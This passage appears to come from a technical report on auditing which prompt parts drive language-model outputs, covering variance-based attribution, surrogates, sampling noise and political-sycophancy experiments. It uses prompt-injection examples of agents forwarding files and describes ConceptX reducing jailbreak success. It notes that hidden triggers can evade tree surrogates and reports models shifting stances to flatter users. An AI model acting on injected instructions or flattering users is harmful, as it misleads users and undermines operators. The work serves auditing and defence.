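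Grouping is the simplest way to save runs. An auditor can treat each message or paragraph as one part, find the ones that matter, and then divide only those into sentences. This is safe if the auditor uses total indices, because a group's total index includes every effect that involves any of its members. It is therefore at least as large as any member's own total index, and if it is zero, the auditor can rule out the whole group. Qin and colleagues save runs similarly, by merging related words into phrases and treating uninformative words as fixed background.

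Another approach is to fit a *surrogate*, a simple formula that predicts the model's output from which parts are present. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete a random half of the sentences, on average, from the material a model was given, and record the probability that it would still write its original response. After repeating this several times, they fit

log-odds of the response ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …,

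where *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's attribution. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This makes it possible to estimate more weights than there are runs, provided that only a few sentences matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have taken 98 deletions and the two-matrix scheme with *N* = 1,000 would have taken 100,000 runs.

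Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one set of news articles to summarize. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the log probability of the response. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or did better than gradient norms, attention weights, semantic similarity and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method for choosing a single sentence to remove, but its scores are less suited to choosing several because it removes only one sentence at a time.

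Sobol indices can be computed directly from the weights of a linear surrogate. If each sentence is present half the time, independently of the others, the share of the variance in the surrogate's output due to sentence *i* is *wᵢ*² divided by the sum of all the squared weights, where *wᵢ* is the sentence's weight. For two sentences with weights of 4 and 2, the shares are 16/20 and 4/20. Each sentence's first-order and total indices are equal because a linear surrogate has no interactions between sentences, but the language model itself may have them.

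Whether two inputs interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose a leak has log-odds of −8 when neither of two sentences is present, −4 with either one and 0 with both. Each sentence adds 4, so there is no interaction on this scale. As probabilities, the three values are 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.5, and the interaction accounts for 30% of the variance. Security teams usually care about the probability of a leak, so they should convert the surrogate's predictions to probabilities before calculating the indices.

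*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate that can represent interactions, built from many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. A tree that splits first on whether the rule is present and then on whether the injection is present captures their joint effect. Butler and colleagues found that in language models, strong interactions among several parts usually come with strong effects of smaller subsets of those parts, and their method relies on this pattern. When they removed one part at a time from the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest.

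ProxySPEX used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masked prompts for *n* parts. That is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts, while an earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000. For 500 tokens, it would be roughly 9,000 to 36,000, compared with 502,000 for the two-matrix scheme. On texts of up to 512 words, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate.

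ProxySPEX converts the trees into a sum of terms *F*(*T*), one for each set *T* of parts. When each part is present half the time, the squares of these terms are the variances in Sobol's decomposition, so the total index of part *i* is

*Tᵢ* = Σ *F*(*T*)² over sets that include *i* / Σ *F*(*T*)² over all nonempty sets.

Butler and colleagues list the numerator as "influence", so an auditor can get Sobol indices from a ProxySPEX run without running the language model again. But these indices describe the trees and are only as good as the trees' predictions. Butler and colleagues warn that the trees do poorly when several parts of the prompt have a joint effect but no effect individually or in smaller groups. A deliberately hidden trigger might work that way, so a low index from the trees is weaker evidence of safety than one from direct runs of the model.

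The surrogates that take the least compute need no new runs of the original model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate network on recorded prompts and responses to score how well a prompt sentence fits a response sentence. But a sentence can fit a response well without having caused it, and the recorded data alone may not be enough to tell the difference. An auditor should check the highest-scoring prompt sentences by deleting them and running the model again.

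### When inputs are correlated

Sobol's decomposition assumes that the inputs are independent, which is often untrue of recorded prompts. A rule about refunds tends to appear with questions about refunds, and an email tends to appear with a request to answer it. Suppose an output goes up by one point for each of two parts that is present. Each part appears in half of the prompts, but the two are present or absent together in three-quarters of them, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Each part's first-order index is 0.75, because knowing whether one part is present also helps predict whether the other is. Once the other part is known, only a quarter of the variance remains, so the total index is 0.25. With independent inputs, the total index is never smaller than the first-order index.

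Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) reported this kind of reversal in *The Token Efficiency Index*, which scores how efficiently 39 organizations spend money on AI. The score combines how often an organization reuses stored input, how many times it reads each stored item, and how much it uses expensive models. The number of reads per stored item had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the measure's correlation of −0.30 with how often organizations reuse stored input, and advise treating the indices as approximate.

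Their warning is sound, but the explanation is doubtful. They describe the estimator as drawing each measure separately from its own distribution. Values drawn that way are uncorrelated even if the original data were correlated, so the reversal may be sampling error. The sign of the correlation doesn't fit their explanation well either. In a simple sum like the one above, a correlation of −0.30 gives a first-order index of 0.35 and a total of 0.65, which is the usual order. Their score is more complicated than a sum, so this comparison isn't conclusive. An auditor who sees a first-order index clearly above the total should check both the correlations and the sample size before interpreting either index.

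Someone auditing a prompt can avoid correlation by building the test prompts from independently chosen parts, but some combinations will be unnatural, such as a request to answer an email in a prompt that contains no email. Someone who has only logs can't choose the parts. The standard estimators don't work on dependent data, though *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* points to several workarounds that estimate the indices directly from existing inputs and outputs.

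*Shapley effects* are another remedy. An input's Shapley effect is the extra share of the variance explained when that input is added to the ones before it, averaged over all possible orders. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a part explains 0.75 of the variance if it comes first and adds 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 0.5. The effects are never negative and add up to 1, even when the inputs are correlated. When the inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide the variance from each interaction equally among the parts involved.

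However, Shapley effects can give credit to a part of the prompt that does not affect the output. If the output depends only on the first part, and the second part has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, the second still gets an effect of 0.125 because it helps to predict the output. This is reasonable for forecasting but misleading in an audit of control, since changing the second part alone would not change the output. An auditor can catch this mistake by changing only that part.

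## Word-by-word testing when answers vary by chance

A language model normally chooses each token at random, using the probabilities it has calculated, so one prompt can produce many different answers. If an auditor changes a word and the answer changes, the difference may be due to chance. The auditor therefore needs to run each version of the prompt several times, producing *replicates*, and compare the two sets of answers.

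Making the model always choose the most likely token is a poor substitute. This setting hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. It also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Messing cites tests in which accuracy still varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points.

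### Comparing two sets of answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, introduced *Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, or DBSA, for models that an auditor can reach only through an interface. It needs no gradients or token probabilities. For each word in the prompt, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Ask GPT-4 for three or four close synonyms, and put each of them in the word's place in turn.
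2. Collect one set of answers to the original prompt and another to each changed prompt. The code collects 40 answers per version by default.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, so that two answers with the same meaning but different wording get similar numbers.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of embeddings, and a p-value for it.
5. Average the distances and the p-values over the synonyms, and over all the places where the word occurs.

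The measure in step 4 is the *energy distance*,

*E* = 2*A* − *B* − *C*,

where *A* is the average distance between an answer from one set and an answer from the other, and *B* and *C* are the average distances within each set. Suppose a legal assistant always advises a client either to settle or to fight, and the distance between two answers is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. It advises settling in 20 of 40 answers to the original prompt and 24 of 40 answers to the changed one. Then *A* is 0.50, *B* is 0.50 and *C* is 0.48, so *E* is 0.02.

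To test whether chance alone could easily produce such a distance, DBSA pools the 80 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of 40 and recalculates *E*. It does this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original. In this example the p-value is about 0.5, so the result is no evidence that the word matters.

The distance alone would be misleading, because it tends to be above zero even for a word with no effect. The averages *B* and *C* include each answer's distance to itself, which is always 0, so they are slightly too small. With 40 answers per version and advice split evenly between settling and fighting, a word with no effect scores 0.025 on average, more than the 0.02 in the example. DBSA's heat maps show scores relative to one another, so one word will be the darkest even if no word has an effect.

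### The defendant's name and other examples

Rauba and colleagues offer DBSA as an exploratory tool and illustrate it with examples, since nobody knows the correct scores for a closed model. In two examples, a model gives legal advice about a person accused of a crime. One heat map is darkest on the alleged crime. The other shows that the answers depended on the person's name, which should be irrelevant. Rauba and colleagues suggest such a result could prompt an investigation.

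If the answers repeat the name, changing it in the prompt changes their embeddings even when the advice stays the same. To rule out this harmless explanation, an auditor can replace the name in every answer with a placeholder before embedding the answers, or compare only the advice. The new name also matters, because names have no synonyms and a substitute may suggest a different sex or nationality.

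In a medical example, a model received notes on a 45-year-old man with heart failure. None of the five highest-scoring words had a p-value below 0.05, and Rauba and colleagues concluded that the model was stable. The evidence is weak, partly because DBSA averages p-values across a word's synonyms. If one synonym changes the answers drastically, with a p-value of 0.002, and two others do nothing, with p-values of 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.37, which hides the effect. When none of three synonyms has any effect and their p-values are independent, the average falls below 0.05 only about once in 1,800 cases, instead of the usual one in 20. Such a strict test misses many real effects. Reporting the p-value for each synonym, with a correction for the number of tests, would avoid this.

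Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models and found rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. They cite GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of related models that agree more, but the correlation between those two was only 0.14, the median of the 21 pairs. Low correlations could mean that the models depend on different words or that the scores are mostly noise. Running the analysis twice on one model would help distinguish these explanations. Rauba and colleagues instead increased the number of answers and found that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stabilized. This shows that small samples are unreliable, but it doesn't show how repeatable either model's ranking is.

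DBSA requires many answers from the model. One of the test prompts, about an executive accused of insider trading, has 36 words and punctuation marks, and DBSA replaces both. With three substitutes for each and 40 answers to every version of the prompt, including the original, the default settings require 36 × 3 × 40 + 40 = 4,360 answers. A 1,000-word system prompt would require about 120,000. Testing ten whole paragraphs, with one replacement for each, would require 440.

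### One word at a time

DBSA is a local method because the many answers it samples come only from the original prompt and from prompts that differ from it by one word. Rauba and colleagues define a word's sensitivity much like a gradient, as the change in the answers divided by the change in the word, as the latter becomes very small. DBSA approximates this with near neighbors, and its final score leaves out the division.

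Some substitutes are closer in meaning to the original word than others. In the insider-trading prompt, GPT-4's substitutes for "accused" included "charged", which hardly changes the meaning. But those for "trading" included "market manipulation", a different offense, and those for "his" included "her". A word can therefore score high because its substitutes changed the prompt's meaning. Replacing a word with a synonym also doesn't test the effect of removing it. A low score means that the answer doesn't depend on the exact wording, but the instruction that contains the word may still be decisive.

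Changing one word at a time misses joint effects, as single deletions do. If a system prompt twice forbids sharing files, a milder word in one place may change nothing. Rauba and colleagues leave testing larger units, and dividing the variance among them, to future work. But *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) presents the comparison for any change to a prompt, so an auditor could use it to test the effect of swapping a whole rule or email.

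*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) describes ConceptX, a method that changes several words at once. It keeps a random selection of the prompt's content words and removes the others or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms. A word's score is the difference in the answers' average similarity to a target text between prompts that keep the word and prompts that don't. In one test, editing the words ConceptX identified in prompts designed to get around a model's safety training reduced the prompts' success rate from 46% to 24%. Amara and colleagues mostly made the models choose the most likely token at each step, which makes replicates unnecessary but shows only one of the possible answers to each prompt.

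### How much answers vary by chance

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt, and collected 100 answers from each model to each version. One version was a plain request, five used a deliberate strategy, such as a creative persona or a worked example, and four had minor changes, such as typing errors. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and fluency was the number of ideas.

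| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model and prompt together | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs of one prompt on one model | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Several of the prompts were meant to make the ideas more original, but none was meant to change the number of ideas. The same ten prompts could therefore seem to have a large effect or almost none, depending on what the experimenter measured.

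Chance accounts for a larger share of the variance in an audit than the bottom row shows, because an auditor usually tests one model, which removes the variance between models. For originality, chance accounts for 10.56 of the remaining 59.06 points, or 18%. For fluency, the number of ideas, it accounts for 33.70 of 48.75 points, or 69%, so with one answer per prompt, most of the differences would have been noise. These figures are averages over the 12 models, each with its provider's default settings.

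### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent forwards a file in 50% of runs, and an auditor wants to be able to detect that rewording a rule raises this to 60%. The usual standard is *80% power*, which means that the test should detect a real change of this size four times out of five, while giving a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing changed. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the standard formula for the number of runs, which for a comparison of two versions becomes

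*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.10² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term adds the variances of a single run under the two versions, and the last is the square of the difference to be detected. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 runs per version is a safe figure. Other changes need very different numbers:

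| Change in how often the agent acts | Runs per version, about |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | 390 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 |
| 50% to 90% | 20 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

With its default of 40 answers, DBSA has only about a 15% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, so a pale word on its heat map may still have an effect of that size. The default is adequate for large effects, such as an injected instruction that makes an agent send a file nearly every time.

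Testing ten parts takes about 390 runs for the original prompt and 390 for each changed one, or 4,290 in total. Each extra test also adds another chance of a false alarm. If the auditor lowers the threshold for each test from 5% to 0.5% to allow for this, each prompt needs about 650 runs, and the total rises to around 7,200.

A small pilot can make answers look more stable than they are. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) used ten runs per prompt to study how often AI search engines mention a brand. Averages over different sets of nine of those runs barely differ, because any two sets share at least eight runs. According to the study, this overlap accounts for part of the apparent precision.

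With enough runs, almost any rewording produces a statistically significant difference. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) found that standard tests too often reported a difference between wordings meant to be equivalent, and it proposes testing a change against a set of irrelevant rewordings. An auditor can do the same by paraphrasing a rule several times and checking whether removing it changes the agent's behavior more than the paraphrases do.

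### Where to spend the runs

Repeated runs of the same prompt reduce only the variation from random sampling. If the question concerns one prompt, as in an incident investigation, that is the variation the auditor needs to reduce. If it concerns many prompts, running new prompts is often a better use of the budget.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows why with simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. Three models rated each request with four wordings of the instructions, and did so five times. For an average over *q* wordings, *m* models and *r* runs of each combination, the error variance is

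0.052/*q* + 0.154/*m* + 0.072/(*qm*) + 0.108/(*qmr*).

The first three terms stand for how much the ranking of requests changes with the wording, with the model, and with the specific combination of the two. The last term stands for chance, and it is the only one that more runs shrink. Kishore's measure of reliability divides the variance between requests, 1.089, by the sum of that variance and the error. One run of one wording on one model gives a reliability of 0.74. Five runs raise this to 0.78, and no number of runs would raise it above 0.80. Four runs spread over two wordings and two models reach 0.88.

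Messing reached a similar conclusion from real data, using a safety benchmark in which models judged other models' replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular replies for another 16.7%. Chance variation in repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. A much larger design with eight repeats cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5%. An auditor who uses a model to decide whether an agent's replies are harmful may therefore gain more from adding a second judge than from adding runs.

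The share of variance that a factor explains depends on what the experiment included. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analyzed 12,933 answers about 20 brands, using three providers, eight languages and 15 prompts. The language of the query explained 26.49% of the variance in sentiment, and the brand explained 1.46%. Without the English answers, language explained 5.07% and the brand 2.23%, and the total variance fell by 65%. The program that scored sentiment rated 36% of the English answers negative, but less than 1% of the others. Of the eight languages, the program's documented sentiment training included only English, so the difference may lie partly in the scoring.

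An auditor who planned from the first set of figures would have spent most of the budget on languages. The figures are also a weak guide to the value of repeated runs. The design averaged fewer than two answers per combination of brand, language, provider and prompt, so the leftover variance can include interactions as well as chance. Messing's shares changed less in a similar check. Terms involving judges made up 73% of the variance with all three judges, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left one out.

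Replicates can't correct for changes in the model either. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeated queries about brands, warns that a provider's updates can cause systematic drift that looks like noise. If an auditor runs the original prompt on Monday and the changed one on Friday, the effect of an update in between would look like an effect of the prompt. Alternating the two prompts throughout the test prevents this.

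### Noise in the total index

Chance variation also distorts Sobol indices. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses Jansen's estimator of the total index for its numerical stability. Applied to prompts, this estimator relies on the squared difference between the outputs of two prompts that differ in one part. When answers vary by chance, the outputs differ even if that part has no effect, so the estimated index is above 0 when it should be 0.

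Suppose differences between prompts contribute a variance of 0.10 to the output, and independent noise adds 0.15. The total is 0.25, as it would be for an agent that sends a file in half of all runs. For an inert part, half the average squared difference between two runs is just the noise variance, so the estimated total index is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60. An auditor would conclude that the part is involved in most of the variation, although it does nothing. More generally, a part with a true total index of *T*, as a share of the variance between prompts, gets an estimate of

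(0.10 × *T* + 0.15) / 0.25 = 0.6 + 0.4*T*.

The parts keep the same order on average, but all the estimates lie between 0.6 and 1, so sampling errors can easily reverse that order. *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output* (2018) warns that even moderate noise can make the analysis futile without a correction.

The simplest correction is to measure the noise and subtract it. The auditor runs each prompt in the first sample twice. Half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates the noise variance, here 0.15. The auditor subtracts this from the top and bottom of the fraction. The inert part's estimate is then (0.15 − 0.15) / (0.25 − 0.15) = 0. For a part with a true index of 0.5, the correction changes the estimate from 0.80 to (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.5. With ten parts and 1,000 prompts in each base sample, the extra runs raise the total from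 12,000 to 13,000.

Another correction is to run every prompt several times and analyze the averages. Ten runs per prompt reduce the noise variance to 0.015 and the inert part's index to 0.015 / 0.115, or 0.13, but require ten times as many runs in total. Adding more prompts doesn't remove the remaining bias. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (2022) shows that the bias stays constant if the number of repeats per prompt does, so the repeats have to increase along with the total number of runs.

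Averages can also hide an effect. A system rule might make some replies much longer and others much shorter without changing their average length. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) warns of this loss of information and proposes holding the random numbers fixed instead. The analyst calculates the indices as if the model were deterministic, repeats this with other random numbers, and averages the indices. When the random numbers are fixed, changing an inert part of the prompt doesn't change the output, so that part scores 0. An auditor can do this with a model on their own computer, but a closed model's interface may not allow control of the random numbers.

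### Scores that need fewer samples

If token probabilities are available, an auditor can avoid sampling by keeping one answer fixed. The model calculates the log probability of this answer with the original prompt and with a changed one, and the score is the difference between the two. Testing ten parts this way takes 11 calculations, whereas comparing sampled answers took 4,290 runs.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this idea for single tokens without having to choose a replacement. Their score is

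log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with the token unknown) ].

The probability in the denominator is an average over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. Suppose only three words fit, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the answer has a probability of 0.30 with the first, 0.05 with the second and 0.10 with the third. The average is 0.185. If the prompt contains the first word, its score is log(0.30 / 0.185), or 0.48. If it contains the second, the score is log(0.05 / 0.185), or −1.31, because the answer is less likely with that word than on average.

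Shilpika and colleagues used a negative score to find the cause of a garbled reply from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They had given the model a short text labeled "Passage" and a question about it. The second half of the label, "age", had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence" in its place. The reply became coherent when they changed the label to "Sentence", and the nonsense word "Passentence" worked just as well.

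The method considers only one of the answers a model could give. Changing a rule might make an agent word its refusal differently without making it any less likely to refuse, and the score would still show a large effect. The method also needs token probabilities, which a company's interface often doesn't provide. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it averages over the model's whole vocabulary at each position. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

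Energy-based surrogates work with text alone. The method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* needs 20,000 answers from the closed model to train a scoring network, which then trains a second network to identify the prompt sentences behind a given sentence of an answer. After training, audits need no further queries. LIME, an older method that fits a simple formula to the results of random deletions, took 1,000 queries per prompt, so it would use as many queries on 20 prompts as the surrogate needs for training. Deleting one sentence at a time from a 15-sentence prompt takes 640 answers, with 40 for each version including the intact prompt, and would reach the same total after about 31 prompts.

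In a test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote short biographies from lists of facts. The experimenters then gave it either only the facts that the surrogate had selected or only the others, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the new text supported the original sentence. The scores were 0.620 with the selected facts and 0.512 without them, a gap of 0.108. The gap was 0.131 for LIME and −0.244 for random selection. The surrogate was nearly as good as LIME on this task, but the model often produced a text that supported the sentence even without the facts the surrogate had selected.

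With a surrogate, the auditor gives up direct evidence about the prompt at hand. The surrogate is trained for one task on one model's answers, so an update to that model can make it out of date. Its scores can also differ sharply from other estimates. In one example, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", and the reply used a box of cookies to explain. For one sentence of that reply, the surrogate gave 82% of the credit to the user's request "Explain like I'm five", while GPT-4o-mini, asked to score the same prompt, gave that request none. Deleting the request and sampling new replies would show which estimate was closer.

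## System prompt against user message: two political-stance experiments

Political questions are convenient for comparing the influence of the system prompt with that of the user, because researchers can place each answer on a left-to-right scale. Two studies from July and August 2026 made this comparison in several models. In one, a political persona in the system prompt explained up to a quarter of the variance in a model's stance, but almost none of the variance in how far a user moved that stance. In the other, the system prompt explained about nine-tenths of the variance. These results are compatible because the experimenters measured different outputs and varied the prompts over different ranges.

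### Crossed experiments and eta squared

A *crossed*, or *factorial*, experiment tests every combination of a few versions of each factor. The example below, which uses invented results, crosses a persona in the system prompt with an opinion in the user's message. Each number is the model's stance, from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

| | No opinion | Right-leaning opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing persona | −5 | −1 |
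| Right-wing persona | +3 | +7 |

The overall average is 1. The four results differ from it by −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the squares of these differences add up to 80. The average is −3 with the left-wing persona and 5 with the right-wing one, so each is 4 away from the overall average. If every result equaled its persona's average, the squares would add up to 4 × 4² = 64. The persona's eta squared is therefore 64/80, or 0.80. The same calculation gives 16/80, or 0.20, for the opinion. There is no interaction, because the opinion moves the model 4 points to the right with either persona.

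When every combination appears equally often, eta squared equals the first-order index. Dividing its two sums of squares by the number of results gives Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) and Var(*Y*), the numerator and denominator of that index. The input distribution is then uniform over the experimenter's list of versions.

### A persona, an identity and an opinion

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its views to the user's. They used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, along with a short news item for each that gave evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air quality rules raised new investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. The model under test had to give an opinion on the news item in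 at most 200 words.

Fu and colleagues varied two kinds of information about the user independently. The *identity* was a description of one of nine political groups from a Pew Research Center typology, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". The *opinion* was a first-person argument for the left or the right side of the issue. Either or both could be left out, which gave 30 versions of each of the 450 items, and each of the 13 models answered every version once. For five of the models, Fu and colleagues also used the system prompt to give the model a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona, and limited the user's identity to the same three groups.

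Three judge models scored each answer from −10 to +10, and Fu and colleagues averaged the scores. Two of the judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, were also among the 13 models under test, so they scored their own answers. The judges saw the dilemma, the news item and the answer, but not the user's identity or opinion. They agreed closely on the models' baseline leanings, with rank correlations of at least 0.91 between any two judges. They agreed less on how far an identity and an opinion together had shifted an answer, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.76. On 100 of these answers, the judges' average score had a correlation of 0.63 with ratings by three people. The scores are therefore better evidence about averages over many answers than about any single answer. The whole study cost about $175 in model fees.

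All 13 models shifted toward the politics suggested by the user's identity, even when the user stated no opinion. Most also shifted toward a stated opinion, but the models that reacted strongly to one kind of information tended to react weakly to the other. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's average shift for right-leaning users and its average shift for left-leaning ones. The rank correlation between the identity gap and the opinion gap was −0.76. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap was 4.6 points when the model was given an identity and 10.3 when it was given an opinion. For Kimi-K2.5, the gaps were 15.8 and −5.2, so it moved away from the stated opinion. An auditor who tested only stated opinions would have rated Kimi-K2.5 as resistant to flattering its users.

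For the five models with personas, Fu and colleagues divided the variance in the stance score as follows:

| Model | Persona | User's identity | User's opinion | All interactions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.9% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 58.2% |
| o4-mini | 11.2% | 14.5% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 62.0% |
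| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 11.2% | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 66.4% |

The persona had the largest share for three models, and the user's identity had the largest share for the other two. No single interaction exceeded 4.2%, so the effects were mostly additive. For DeepSeek, including interactions raised the persona's share only from 24.9% to 25.9% (its total index).

The residual is larger than all the other shares combined. Fu and colleagues attribute it to differences between the 450 items, which their analysis did not treat as a factor. The topic the user asked about may therefore have influenced the stance more than the persona did.

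### Where a model stands and how far a user moves it

Fu and colleagues also measured how far a user shifted a model's answers, using the absolute difference between each answer's score and the baseline score for the same setting. The persona explained between 0.1% and 1.3% of the variance in this measure, far less than the user's identity and opinion did. So a persona changed a model's political position but had little effect on how far a user could shift it. An operator who gives an assistant firm political views probably won't prevent sycophancy that way.

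In the invented example, both results come from the same answers. The persona explains 80% of the variance in the stance but none of the variance in the shift. The user's opinion moves the model by 4 points with either persona, from −5 to −1 with one and from +3 to +7 with the other. Subtracting the baseline removes whatever the persona adds to every answer. The persona can then affect the shift only through interactions between persona and user, which were already small in the stance scores. The 1.3% is therefore largely the same finding and adds little independent evidence.

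The measure could also miss an important effect because it ignores the direction of a shift. If a user's opinion moved a model 3 points toward the user with one persona and 3 points away with another, the two shifts would count as the same. The two analyses seem to define the persona factor differently. The analysis of stance compares three personas, whereas Fu and colleagues describe the analysis of shifts as a 2 × 2 × 2 design, in which the model either has a persona or doesn't. Averaging over the three personas could hide differences between them.

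Dropping the sign also affects the finding that identity and opinion together moved a model less than the sum of their separate shifts. The average combined shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the sums were 6.6 to 10.5. Dropping the sign accounts for part of the gap. If an identity moves a model by +3 and an opinion by −3, simple addition gives a combined shift of 0, but the sizes add up to 6. The combined shift also fell short when the identity and the opinion moved the model in the same direction, so dropping the sign doesn't explain the whole gap.

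Whether the persona "controls" the model therefore depends on which output is measured. An auditor can use the stance score to find out what political position users will meet, and the shift to find out whether users with different politics get different answers. Similarly, in Haase and colleagues' creativity test, the same prompts explained much of the variance in originality but little of the variance in the number of ideas.

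### Whose text it was and where it stood

Fu and colleagues put the user's identity in the system prompt, under the heading "User context", and only the opinion in the user's message. This is realistic, because products often store a user profile and insert it into the system prompt. But it means that the source of the information and its position in the prompt vary together, so the table of shares does not compare the system prompt with the user's message.

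For two of the five models, whether the operator or the user appears more influential depends on whether the shares are grouped by source or by position. When o4-mini's shares are grouped by source, the user leads. The two kinds of information about the user explained 22.1% of the variance, including their interaction, and the operator's persona explained 11.2%. When they are grouped by position, the system prompt leads. The persona and the user's identity, both in the system prompt, explained 29.9%, and the opinion in the user's message explained 6.9%. The same reversal occurs for Mistral. For the other three models, the system prompt leads either way. Neither grouping includes the news item, which was also in the user's message and may be the most influential text there.

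The identity and the opinion also differed in form, since the identity was a third-person description of a group and the opinion was an emotional personal argument. The system prompt introduced the identity by telling the model it was writing for a user with this background, which may have encouraged the model to tailor its answer.

In a check on 30 items, Fu and colleagues moved the identity to the user's message for Qwen3-32B and the opinion to the system prompt for Llama-3.3-70B. Both still had a statistically significant effect, so position can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers did not test whether the effects were equally large in both positions, and they left out the personas. To separate the effect of position from the effect of the text, an experimenter would have to place each text in each position for the same model.

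### A user's stated politics and newer models

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They put invented user biographies before survey questions. The 2,700 biographies crossed political ideology with race, gender, age and education. Ideology was the strongest predictor of the answer for every model they analyzed. Its *partial eta squared*, a measure of effect size, was 0.102 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.176 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and between 0.124 and 0.370 for the models with downloadable weights. No other trait exceeded 0.019.

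Partial eta squared leaves out the variance that other factors explain:

partial eta squared = factor / (factor + residual).

Partial eta squared is usually larger than eta squared. DeepSeek's persona share in the earlier table, for example, would rise from 24.9% to 24.9/(24.9 + 61.1), or 29.0%, so it would be a mistake to compare one study's partial figures with another's ordinary ones.

Neither version gives the size of an effect in points. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.68 points on a five-point scale for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-6 Luna had the larger gap but the smaller partial eta squared, presumably because its answers varied more for other reasons. An auditor should report both the gap in points and the partial eta squared.

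Missing answers can distort either one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts and failed more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded the model from this part of the analysis.

### Personas against models

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, compared the influence of the system prompt with that of the choice of model. They wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words, which told the model what it believed. The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths from moderate to radical. A thirteenth version had no persona. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered the 70 questions of 8values, a public political quiz, ten times with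 each version:

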